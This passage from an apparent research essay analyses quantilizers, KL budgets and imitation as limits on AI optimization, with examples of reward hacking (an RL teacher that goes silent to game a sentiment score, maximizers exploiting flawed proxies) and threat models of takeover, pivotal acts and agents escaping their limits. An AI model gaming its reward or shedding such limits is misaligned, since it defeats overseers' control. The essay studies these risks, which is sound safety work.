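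Most of that divergence probably comes from changes in wording that don't improve accuracy. A policy could raise its success rate on a single problem from 10% to 19% with only 0.04 nats of divergence if it changed nothing except how often it is correct. So a policy very close to the base model could achieve the same accuracy, but neither ordinary training nor RL-replace is designed to find the closest such policy.

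### What it costs to find a rare answer

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) give a theoretical reason why training tends to find only answers that the base model already had a reasonable chance of producing. They define the *coverage coefficient* C as the largest factor by which the best KL-regularized policy raises the probability of any response over the base model's. If the base model produces a proof one time in a million and that policy produces it almost every time, C is about a million.

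They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model, regardless of how it explores, needs on the order of C or exp(R/β) samples, whichever is smaller, to come close to the best policy. Here R is the highest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(R/β) is about 22,000.

Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that generates many candidates but obtains rewards for only a few informative ones, so the number of rewards it needs does not depend on C. This matters in fields like battery research, where a proposal is easy to write but expensive to test. Their proofs cover a simplified class of models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features.

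The same C limits the possible harm, just as 1/q does for a quantilizer. Under these assumptions, an answer that takes a lot of compute to find also requires accepting a weak limit on harm.

Step-by-step exploration removes this connection. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that when an algorithm explores from partial responses, the computation it needs depends on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole texts. An answer that takes ten unlikely steps then becomes feasible to find, but, as with evolutionary search, the permitted harm is no smaller.

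### From coverage to a safe q

A high pass@k shows that correct answers have some probability under the base model. Whether a quantilizer with a safe q would select them depends on how small that probability is. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, each attempt has about a 0.27% chance of success. A quantilizer would need a q of about 1/370 to return a correct answer every time, and its expected harm could be up to 370 times that of the base distribution. If the model needs a million attempts to have a 50% chance, the factor is about 1.4 million.

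The experiments therefore support mild optimization for problems that a base model solves at least once in a few hundred or a thousand attempts. Competition problems are often of this kind because they have known solutions and resemble others in the training data. We cannot extend the results to a discovery that a base model would make once in a billion attempts. The models tested are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would eventually enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot.

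Pass@k also requires an answer key. A laboratory working on an open problem does not have one, so its quantilizer will find the rare correct answer only if its proxy reward ranks that answer above hundreds of plausible wrong ones.

A model trained by reinforcement learning is not necessarily as safe as a quantilizer with the same success rate. Even if the base model could already solve every problem that the trained model solves, training without a KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely the model becomes to produce outputs that no benchmark measures.

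These base models are trained on textbooks, expert discussions, polished solutions and text written by other AI systems, so they do not imitate ordinary human behaviour. The word "Alright" may work because it resembles the start of worked solutions in that text; Zhang and colleagues cite research that describes the word as a cue from the training data. A model of what a typical person would write might solve far fewer AIME problems in 256 attempts, and a quantilizer based on it would need a smaller q.

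Some of the starting models had already learned indirectly from earlier reinforcement learning. For one programming comparison, Yue and colleagues used a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues' five models include a similar one. Answers that once took strong optimization to find are therefore common in the base distribution. A quantilizer can reach them with a larger q, but its guarantee is relative to a distribution that strong optimization helped shape, and that baseline includes any harmful habits passed on from DeepSeek-R1.

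## Which settings are both useful and safe

To be both useful and safe, a quantilizer needs a q small enough for it to find the result its designers want but large enough to keep catastrophes rare. Such a q exists only if the base distribution produces the wanted result much more often than it produces a catastrophe.

### The ratio of catastrophe to success

Suppose the wanted result has a base probability of s and a catastrophe has a base probability of c. A quantilizer can raise any probability by at most a factor of 1/q, so it succeeds with probability at most s/q. Reliable success therefore requires a q no larger than s. The same factor applies to the catastrophe, whose probability can reach c/q. At q = s, the largest q that allows reliable success, the guarantee is

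chance of catastrophe ≤ c/s.

Suppose human researchers would propose the decisive battery experiment one time in 1,000, and an experiment that burns down the building one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can propose the decisive experiment nearly every time, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of burning down the building. If people would propose the decisive experiment only one time in a million, q must also be one in a million, and the chance of disaster could be as high as one in 1,000.

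A milder setting does not improve this ratio. At q = 10s the quantilizer succeeds at most 10% of the time, so the laboratory needs at least ten runs on average, each with a tenth of the risk. At q = 1, the laboratory carries out people's own proposals one after another until one succeeds, and the expected number of catastrophes is again c/s. A q below s is worse, because it raises the limit on the risk of catastrophe without making success more likely.

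A developer who deploys an agent widely has to multiply the risk by the number of tasks. The last column assumes that the tasks are independent and that each one is at its limit.

| Base chance of success, s | Base chance of catastrophe, c | Limit for one task, c/s | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 63% |
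| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 63% |

To guarantee less than a 1% chance of any catastrophe in a million tasks, success must be at least 100 million times more likely than catastrophe. Even this guarantee doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of tasks.

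An estimate of such a small c has to come from an argument about what people would and wouldn't do, because nobody can establish it by sampling. Showing with 95% confidence that c is below one in a billion would take about three billion samples, all harmless, and someone would have to be able to recognize a catastrophic proposal among them.

The limit c/s is for the worst case, in which catastrophes score near the top on the proxy reward. If the proxy reward is unrelated to whether an action is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe stays at c for every q. If all catastrophes score below the cut-off, the chance falls to zero. In the first example, if only 1% of the disastrous experiments scored in the top thousandth, the chance would be one in 100 million instead of one in a million. Designers can't count on catastrophes scoring low, though, because control over money, computers or people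 is useful for many goals, so a plan to seize it could score well on many proxies.

Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer gains power only by becoming more dangerous, and the ratio c/s makes that objection precise. To lower c/s, a developer has to change the base distribution. Prompting the model to write as a more capable person might raise s from one in a million to one in 1,000 and c from one in a trillion to one in 10 billion, which would make c/s ten times smaller. Such a prompt could also make c/s larger. Jermyn gives the example of a brilliant, well-meaning biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

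The commenter who replied to Jermyn was making a comparison with an unrestrained optimizer, and by that standard even a one-in-1,000 limit is a large improvement. The commenter considered the statistical trade-off less important than the danger that the base distribution isn't safe to begin with, meaning that c is larger than designers think.

### Counting good and corrupt solutions

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a similar condition for agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few situations, which they call corrupt states. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With rewards between 0 and 1, its average true reward is at least

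δ · (1 − number of corrupt states / number of states above δ).

If there are as many corrupt states as states above the threshold, the guarantee is worthless. If high rewards are plentiful, the best threshold is 1 − √f, where f is the share of states that are corrupt. With f = 0.1%, the agent picks from at least roughly the top 3% of states and loses at most 0.06 of the achievable reward.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that seeks the highest reward, and softmax is a variant that chooses actions more randomly.

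| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Choosing uniformly at random among the tiles that score above 0.8 would earn 0.72 with four goal tiles, close to what the quantilizers earned. With one goal tile it would earn 0.45, but the quantilizer with δ = 0.8 earned far less. Results varied greatly between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing.

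Randomness alone gives little protection. If many different actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks randomly among high-scoring actions will usually end up there. The probability c must therefore include every way of causing a catastrophe, just as s includes every way of expressing a discovery.

Everitt and his co-authors also consider the boat that circled for points instead of racing. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a large range of winning strategies.

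### When quantilizing beats imitating and maximizing

A catastrophe is an extreme case of a loss that the proxy reward leaves out. Carey treats such losses generally by writing the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part. He assumes that people's own actions lose at most k on average through the hidden part, because a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake should at least not make it often. If the hidden part can only subtract from the true reward, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

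expected proxy reward − k/q.

Pure imitation has the same guarantee with q = 1. Quantilizing therefore has the better guarantee when it adds more than k(1/q − 1) to the proxy reward.

The best q is found by adding actions from the top of the ranking down for as long as the next one scores higher than the guarantee so far. In the battery laboratory, where k is 0.5, the guarantee rises through experiment E and falls when F is added. This gives a q of 0.4 and a guaranteed true reward of 4.9, compared with 3.5 for imitation. At q = 0.05 the guarantee is −1.6. If a fire subtracted only 5 points instead of 50, k would be 0.05, the best q would be 0.05, and the guarantee would be 7.4.

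A maximizer has no such guarantee, because people might take the action it chooses so rarely that we could learn almost nothing about its loss from their average. It does have a guarantee if there is a known limit on the hidden loss of any single action. If no experiment could have a hidden loss of more than 2 points, always choosing A would guarantee at least 8. Carey proves that when hidden losses are limited in this way but hidden gains are not, no intermediate q has a better guarantee than both maximization and imitation.

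On this analysis, quantilizing is worthwhile only if a practical task meets four conditions. A modest improvement on human performance, which a small 1/q can supply, must be enough. The proxy reward and the human examples must together cover everything important, so that people seldom make the mistakes the proxy overlooks. The agent must not make the rare, hidden benefits of ordinary human behaviour less likely. Finally, the proxy reward must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify doing more than imitating people. Choosing the next battery experiment plausibly meets all four conditions. Running a government probably doesn't, because its ordinary decisions can have enormous hidden benefits and harms.

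Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and maximizers in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, the car should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a hopping robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

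The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, because the hidden part could never be positive there. Carey's abstract, which reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, is more favourable than these results.

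The failures may come from a shortage of examples. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the best human demonstrations, and the top 1% is only about four of the 380 demonstrations in Video Pinball and 38 of the 3,835 in Hopper. An exact quantilizer might have done better, but developers would face the same shortage at any very small q.

### Deriving q from the proxy's error

Designers usually know neither the hidden losses nor how much loss to accept, so any choice of q can seem arbitrary. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes deriving q from a limit on the proxy's average error under the base distribution. Designers can estimate this error by testing the proxy on cases held out of its training.

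Taylor had already proved that if the average error is at most k, the policy with the best worst-case true reward is a quantilizer. The best q again maximizes the expected proxy reward minus k/q. For Gaussian scores, this gives the following settings, with errors and gains in standard deviations of the proxy reward. The gain is the guaranteed true reward minus the base distribution's average proxy reward.

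| Average error of the proxy, k | Best q | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 3.4 |

These settings are very mild given how accurate the proxies are. To justify a q of one in a million, the average error would have to be about 0.0000002 standard deviations.

Testing alone can hardly establish such accuracy. Suppose a laboratory checks its proxy on 1,000 typical proposals and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, the proxy could still be wrong on about 0.3% of proposals, possibly by the full width of the scale. If the scale spans ten standard deviations, k could be 0.03, and the best q is about 7%. With 1,000 comparisons, the rule that Aouad and colleagues propose would allow selection as strict as about one in 1,000, because it aims for a good average result rather than a guarantee against the worst case.

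Gillen's own version uses more information than a single average. The agent has a probability distribution over the true reward of each policy, and the limit applies to how improbable the real values are under that distribution. The resulting policy often looks like a quantilizer, but it sometimes excludes the highest scorers because their estimates are too uncertain. For example, a battery laboratory that had rarely tested overcharging might exclude experiment A.

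The method depends on having a good limit on the error, and theoretical limits can be very loose. Gillen cites an upper limit of about 16% for a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when its true error is around 1.8%. Overestimating k tenfold makes q seven to nine times larger than necessary. The calculation also takes the bottom of the scale as the worst possible outcome, so a catastrophe far worse than that still needs its own estimate of c.

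One commenter objected that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality matters only if designers face that problem. Gillen agreed, and argued that the problem they face is how to avoid selecting for the proxy's errors.

A well-chosen q protects people only while the agent keeps using it. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggests penalizing policies that gain much more power than expected.

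### Why an imitator weakens a KL budget

A base distribution that models people may give some probability to a catastrophe that no person would cause. Suppose human researchers would never run experiment A, but a model trained on their proposals gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model still imitates the humans very closely, since their divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the humans.

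Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this gap can make a KL budget ineffective against a capable agent. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, and updates on what people have done. They show that once a simple unprecedented event has occurred, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator, however safe the people it imitates were.

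The proof takes any hypothesis about human behaviour and builds a second one that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts the actions of a reward maximizer. If the second hypothesis takes Δ extra bits to write down, its prior probability is lower by a factor of 2^Δ. No past observation counts against it, because the event has never happened. After the event, the imitator must therefore give the maximizer's behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can then adopt that behaviour for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, or 0.69 · Δ nats.

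Δ depends on how long it takes to describe the reward, the event and a search for good policies, and on a number that sets how close to the maximum the agent aims. Cohen and colleagues consider the fixed part small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even a few hundred bits is more than 100 nats. The theorem would show that a maximizer fits within a budget of 20 nats only if the whole description took less than 29 bits. It therefore leaves open whether a tight budget is safe, and it is most worrying for an agent with a large budget over a long life.

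More training data barely helps. It does not change the length of the description of the reward or the search, and only uses up the simplest new events, so that the next one takes slightly longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, the budget that makes the best use of a proxy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the useful budget could outgrow the safe one as a developer collects more data.

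Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Limiting this distance makes only the actions that maximize the proxy reward more likely, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of trusted people. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

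### A teacher with 10 or 20 nats

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A small sentiment model scored the student's replies, and the teacher earned more reward the more positive they were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the teacher could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence in total. The researchers built this limit into the agent's architecture because, with an ordinary KL penalty, the agent either learned as if there were no penalty or failed to learn.

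With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then replied with nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, more empty messages used almost none of it, because Mixtral itself was likely to continue the pattern. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost all of its budget trying.

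Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged pairs of conversations and preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce an output that the base model would produce only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral suggests. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. They advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

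The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, since silence is simple regardless of the reward. Mixtral is not a Bayesian predictor, and condescending silence is far less harmful than a catastrophe. The seven training runs used one base model and one reward, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. The cautious imitator has not been tested because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

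A quantilizer that samples whole courses of action would be less affected by an imitator's uncertainty. Suppose the imitator gives a reward-maximizing policy a probability of one in a billion, a Δ of about 30 bits. An agent with a KL budget of 21 nats can adopt that policy with certainty. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would adopt it at most one time in a million, but it would be useful only if the result its designers want is common enough to be found at that q.

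## Whether transformative work needs strong optimization

A quantilizer can be both useful and safe only if the result its designers want is much more common under the base distribution than a catastrophe is. Pessimists argue that the most important work fails this condition badly. The work they have in mind is *transformative*, which means that it changes the world as much as a major technological revolution, or ends a period of acute risk from AI. Their argument has four premises:

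1. Someone has to carry out a task that changes the world's situation, such as ending the period in which any well-equipped group can build a dangerous AI.
2. Every solution to that task is nearly impossible under any base distribution that people trust.
3. A mildly optimizing agent cannot make such a solution likely.
4. Loosening the limit until the agent can do so removes the protection that the limit gave.

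### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls a task of this kind a *pivotal act*. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the hardware for AI is everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. A leader that builds only weak, safe systems does nothing to stop them. His usual example of an act that would stop them is using an AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He does not recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the real task would take, and considers it a mild overestimate.

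Yudkowsky also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning tasks that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do and that would still stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If such a task existed, he reasons, people could do it now without the AI.

People may have left a task undone because they lack the labour for it rather than the ability. Running a worldwide inspection regime for AI hardware, or working through an enormous backlog of safety research, might take a million person-years of ordinary skilled work. An AI system could supply that labour without being better than a good human expert at anything.

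The AI also doesn't need to perform the decisive act itself. Jan Leike discussed a plan of this kind on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He was then leading a team at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls a system that matches top human experts at this work an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He argues that with such a system, people could do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster.

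Pessimists can reply that this only moves the difficulty, because competitors keep working while the research goes on, and afterwards somebody still has to use the results to change the situation. Pessimists can also accept that the task is research but argue that the research is too hard for a mild agent.

### How improbable a solution might be

Yudkowsky thinks that human words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a system trained to imitate text learns from impoverished data. He doubts that such a system can become powerful unless it contains inner intelligences that work out what people are thinking, and he argues that it would then no longer really be imitating people. On this view, a base distribution learned from human text is either too weak to contain the solution or too unlike human behavior to trust.

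One answer is that children learn to think partly from other people's words, and it is hard to rule out that a machine could do the same. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a powerful imitator can be trusted, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so would be imitating people very badly and would be easy to tell from a person.

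Cohen and Hutter also respond to Yudkowsky's older argument that a good predictor needs a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize resources to predict better. They point out that the part's decisions would never have affected anything outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its effects would therefore cover only that computation, and the part would have no reason to consider acting on the world. This is a theoretical argument about which models a learning system finds simplest, and nobody has tested it on a system powerful enough for the danger to arise.

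Solutions may also be improbable because good long-run outcomes may be unlikely given the status quo. A quantilizer could be designed to limit how far it shifts the future, instead of only how unusual its own actions are. If the world has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a good outcome when everyone carries on as usual, such a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to 10% at most. Its guarantee against harm would also be empty, since it would cap the chance of a bad outcome at 100 times 99.9%, which is more than 100%. For someone who puts the chance of a good outcome at 20%, q = 0.2 is enough to let the quantilizer raise it to as much as 100%, so part of this disagreement is about how much danger the world is already in.

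### Quantity and speed

Carey notes that projects to imitate human reasoning can produce faster thinking but not better thinking, and counts this as a disadvantage. Others believe that a large amount of fast thinking would be sufficient.

In the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen, who later led the work on KL budgets and imitators, proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, images and videos, and recording what they type in response. A developer would train a model to predict their responses, freeze it, and run very many copies much faster than people think. Cohen asks whether these copies could use global coordination and policing to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He acknowledges that someone would still have to convince every serious laboratory to stick to imitation.

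Leike similarly argues that automated alignment researchers don't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because they can work faster and try more things.

If a developer ran 100,000 copies of a competent researcher, each at ten times human speed, the copies would do a million researcher-years of work in one year of ordinary working hours. A field of 1,000 people would need 1,000 years to do as much.

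How much this helps the copies depends on the problem. Suppose a solution takes ten insights in a fixed order, and a researcher who knows the earlier ones has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of finding the next. The human field finds one every ten years on average, and the copies find one every 3.7 days. In the second row of the table, researchers also need six months to absorb each insight before they can find the next, which takes the copies 18 days. The third row adds a year-long physical test, such as ageing a battery cell.

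| What each of the ten steps requires | 1,000 people | 100,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insight alone | 100 years | 37 days | 4 days |
| The insight and six months of study | 105 years | 219 days | 186 days |
| The insight, the study and a one-year test | 115 years | 10.6 years | 10.5 years |

When study time limits the work, extra copies of an AI help little and only faster thinking speeds it up. Neither helps much if the work depends on long tests. A laboratory can test several ideas at once, and careful thought may make some tests unnecessary, but a test that requires aging a cell for a year will take a year unless researchers find a quicker test that predicts the result.

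The example also assumes that the insights are ones human researchers could plausibly have. If a researcher's chance of finding the next insight were one in a trillion per year, even a million copies working at ten times human speed would take about 100,000 years to find it. Finding it sooner would require better thinking, not just faster thinking.

Copies of one model also share its blind spots. An approach that the model would never generate might still occur to one of 1,000 people with different educations. A frozen model also may not learn as a person does. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on AI alignment, attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation, and that of human brains to reinforcement learning. If this is right, a frozen model might reproduce a good week of research but be unable to keep learning over a decade.

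In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, the main worry is that a dangerous AI would be built before a safe imitator. The imitator must model people in detail, including their values, while a reinforcement learner can ignore whatever its task doesn't require, as programs did when they mastered chess without any model of a person. Cohen replies that an AI trying to take over the world would have to predict how people reason strategically and how to fool them, so it would need to model the most difficult part of human thinking anyway. The commenter who raised the worry was not convinced, since an AI might find a way to kill everyone without modeling people in that much detail.

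### Automated research in 2026

Two experiments in 2026 measured how much research AI agents could do on their own. Both used commercial models that their developers had trained heavily, including by reinforcement learning. The results are therefore evidence about how hard the research is, but they do not show that a mildly optimizing agent could do any of it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one on a small model for about half an hour, and shared their scores on several safety benchmarks.

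The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

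The agents did this mostly with familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used a standard family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents produced ideas that the judge considered more novel than the human ones. In an open-ended audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. For faults that a benchmark can measure, familiar methods and many attempts achieved a lot, which is evidence against the claim that useful safety research is nearly impossible under a human-like distribution.

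Each agent in the experiment cost about $4 per hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 per hour. Running 100,000 such agents around the clock would cost about $3.5 billion a year, before the cost of any experiments. Each experiment the agents ran took only half an hour, so one agent could run about 17,500 of them in sequence in a year. If each took five days, it could run only 73. Chen and colleagues expect the length of experiments to matter because some faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so progress on alignment could become slower than progress on capabilities.

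Agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent, also built on Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

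The agents did all the engineering, including debugging and running hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they showed poor judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing the design.

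More resources might not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two research questions are a small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

These results suggest that making many attempts works when agents can use a score to choose which ones to build on. Without such a score, 100,000 copies of the same agent might mostly produce papers with the same faults. People designed the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and this may be the part of the work that is hardest to scale up by adding agents.

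### One leap or many steps

Ten insights with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, about as rare as move 37, have a combined probability of 10^(−40). No quantilizer with a moderate q could be expected to produce all ten in one draw. A policy limited by a KL budget alone could reach rarer solutions, but only because it has no cap on how much more likely each action becomes.

Researchers, however, find insights one at a time and keep each one, so the ten steps above take about 100,000 researcher-years in total. The imitators who do this work can act exactly as people would, with no optimization (q = 1), as long as someone recognizes each insight when it appears.

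Mild selection could then speed up the work. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always performs at a level that people reach one time in 100. Cohen and colleagues similarly claim that agents that stay close to a cautious imitator offer a route to decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not to the best performance possible. That level of performance could be enough if the task needs a lot of very good work.

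The pessimist replies that some problems can't be broken into recognizable steps. If a problem takes ten insights, and nobody can tell that the first nine are progress until the tenth arrives, the agents must in effect find all ten in one draw. Alignment research may contain problems like this. Carlsmith distinguishes what he calls conceptual alignment research from other alignment research, and hopes that automating the other research first will help people automate the conceptual research safely. He thinks there is "a real shot" at safely automating the whole field, but also calls failure plausible.

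### What a looser limit gives up

Suppose that people cause a catastrophe once in a billion researcher-years. A million researcher-years of faithful imitation would then carry a risk of about 0.1%. If the agents instead quantilize with q = 0.01, the risk could rise to 10% if each catastrophe results from a single decision, and higher if catastrophes take several decisions.

The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption, and the historical evidence for it is weak. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and none has taken control of humanity. If their lives were a fair sample, we could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100 billion lives. But almost none of those people had the means to take control, and none could work with 100,000 fast copies of themselves. Some commenters on Cohen's proposal also doubted that people, or good imitations of them, would behave safely in such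 extreme circumstances.

Yudkowsky expects protection to fail because a plan that people could not have devised works by using facts they don't know, so they cannot foresee all of its consequences. A system able to carry out a pivotal act would also be able to cause a catastrophe. A limit loose enough to allow the act might therefore allow the catastrophe too, and a proxy reward might rank plans for both near the top.

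This argument is strong for an AI that acts directly on the world but weaker for one that does research, because people can study a result before they use it. The danger then shifts from hostile plans to mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing safety case with critical errors, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe.

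People make convincing mistakes fairly often, so a base distribution that imitates people offers little protection against such mistakes here. Suppose that one human proposal in 1,000 is a sound way to align a stronger AI, and one in 100 looks equally sound but is wrong. A quantilizer that ranks proposals by how sound they look would pick a wrong one ten times out of eleven, even at the best q. If reviewers caught 99% of the wrong proposals, it would pick a sound one ten times out of eleven.

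It is unknown whether AI reviewers could be that discerning. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewers rejected every draft and noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers could recognize bad research or would have rejected anything.

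## How KL coefficients and divergence budgets are chosen

What a mildly optimizing agent can achieve depends on how tightly its optimization is limited. For a language model, developers usually set this limit in training through β, the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference policy, rather than through a divergence budget. They mostly choose the value by trying several and keeping the one that produces the best-rated outputs.

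### Where the penalty enters

In an early OpenAI experiment on learning from human choices, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put the penalty in the reward. After the model writes a response y to a prompt x, the training program computes

R = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / P(y|x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, and π and P are the response's probabilities under the model in training and the reference policy. The logarithm averages out to the KL divergence. If the model has become 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain battery proposal, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β = 0.1 the proposal loses 0.69 points.

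Ziegler and his co-authors wanted the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In some tasks, people judged only a text's style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Many developers apply the penalty token by token. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), each token's penalty is β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, while the reward model's score is added only at the last token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the same total as a single penalty on the whole response. For example, if a response has three tokens with ratios of 1, 2 and 5, their penalties are 0, 0.69β and 1.61β. The total is 2.30β, the same as for a whole response that has become ten times as likely. With separate penalties, the training algorithm can attribute the total to particular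 tokens.

A developer can instead add the penalty to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, as *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) both do. When the penalty is in the reward, the algorithm counts later penalties as consequences of earlier choices, so it can learn to avoid an opening that leads to heavily penalized text. A token-by-token penalty in the loss usually pulls each token's probabilities towards those of the reference policy without accounting for how that token affects later text.

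### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so the training program estimates it from the responses it samples. The simplest estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for each response to the reference policy's. This estimate is noisy, and it can be negative for a single sample because the model sometimes writes a response that the reference policy was more likely to write.

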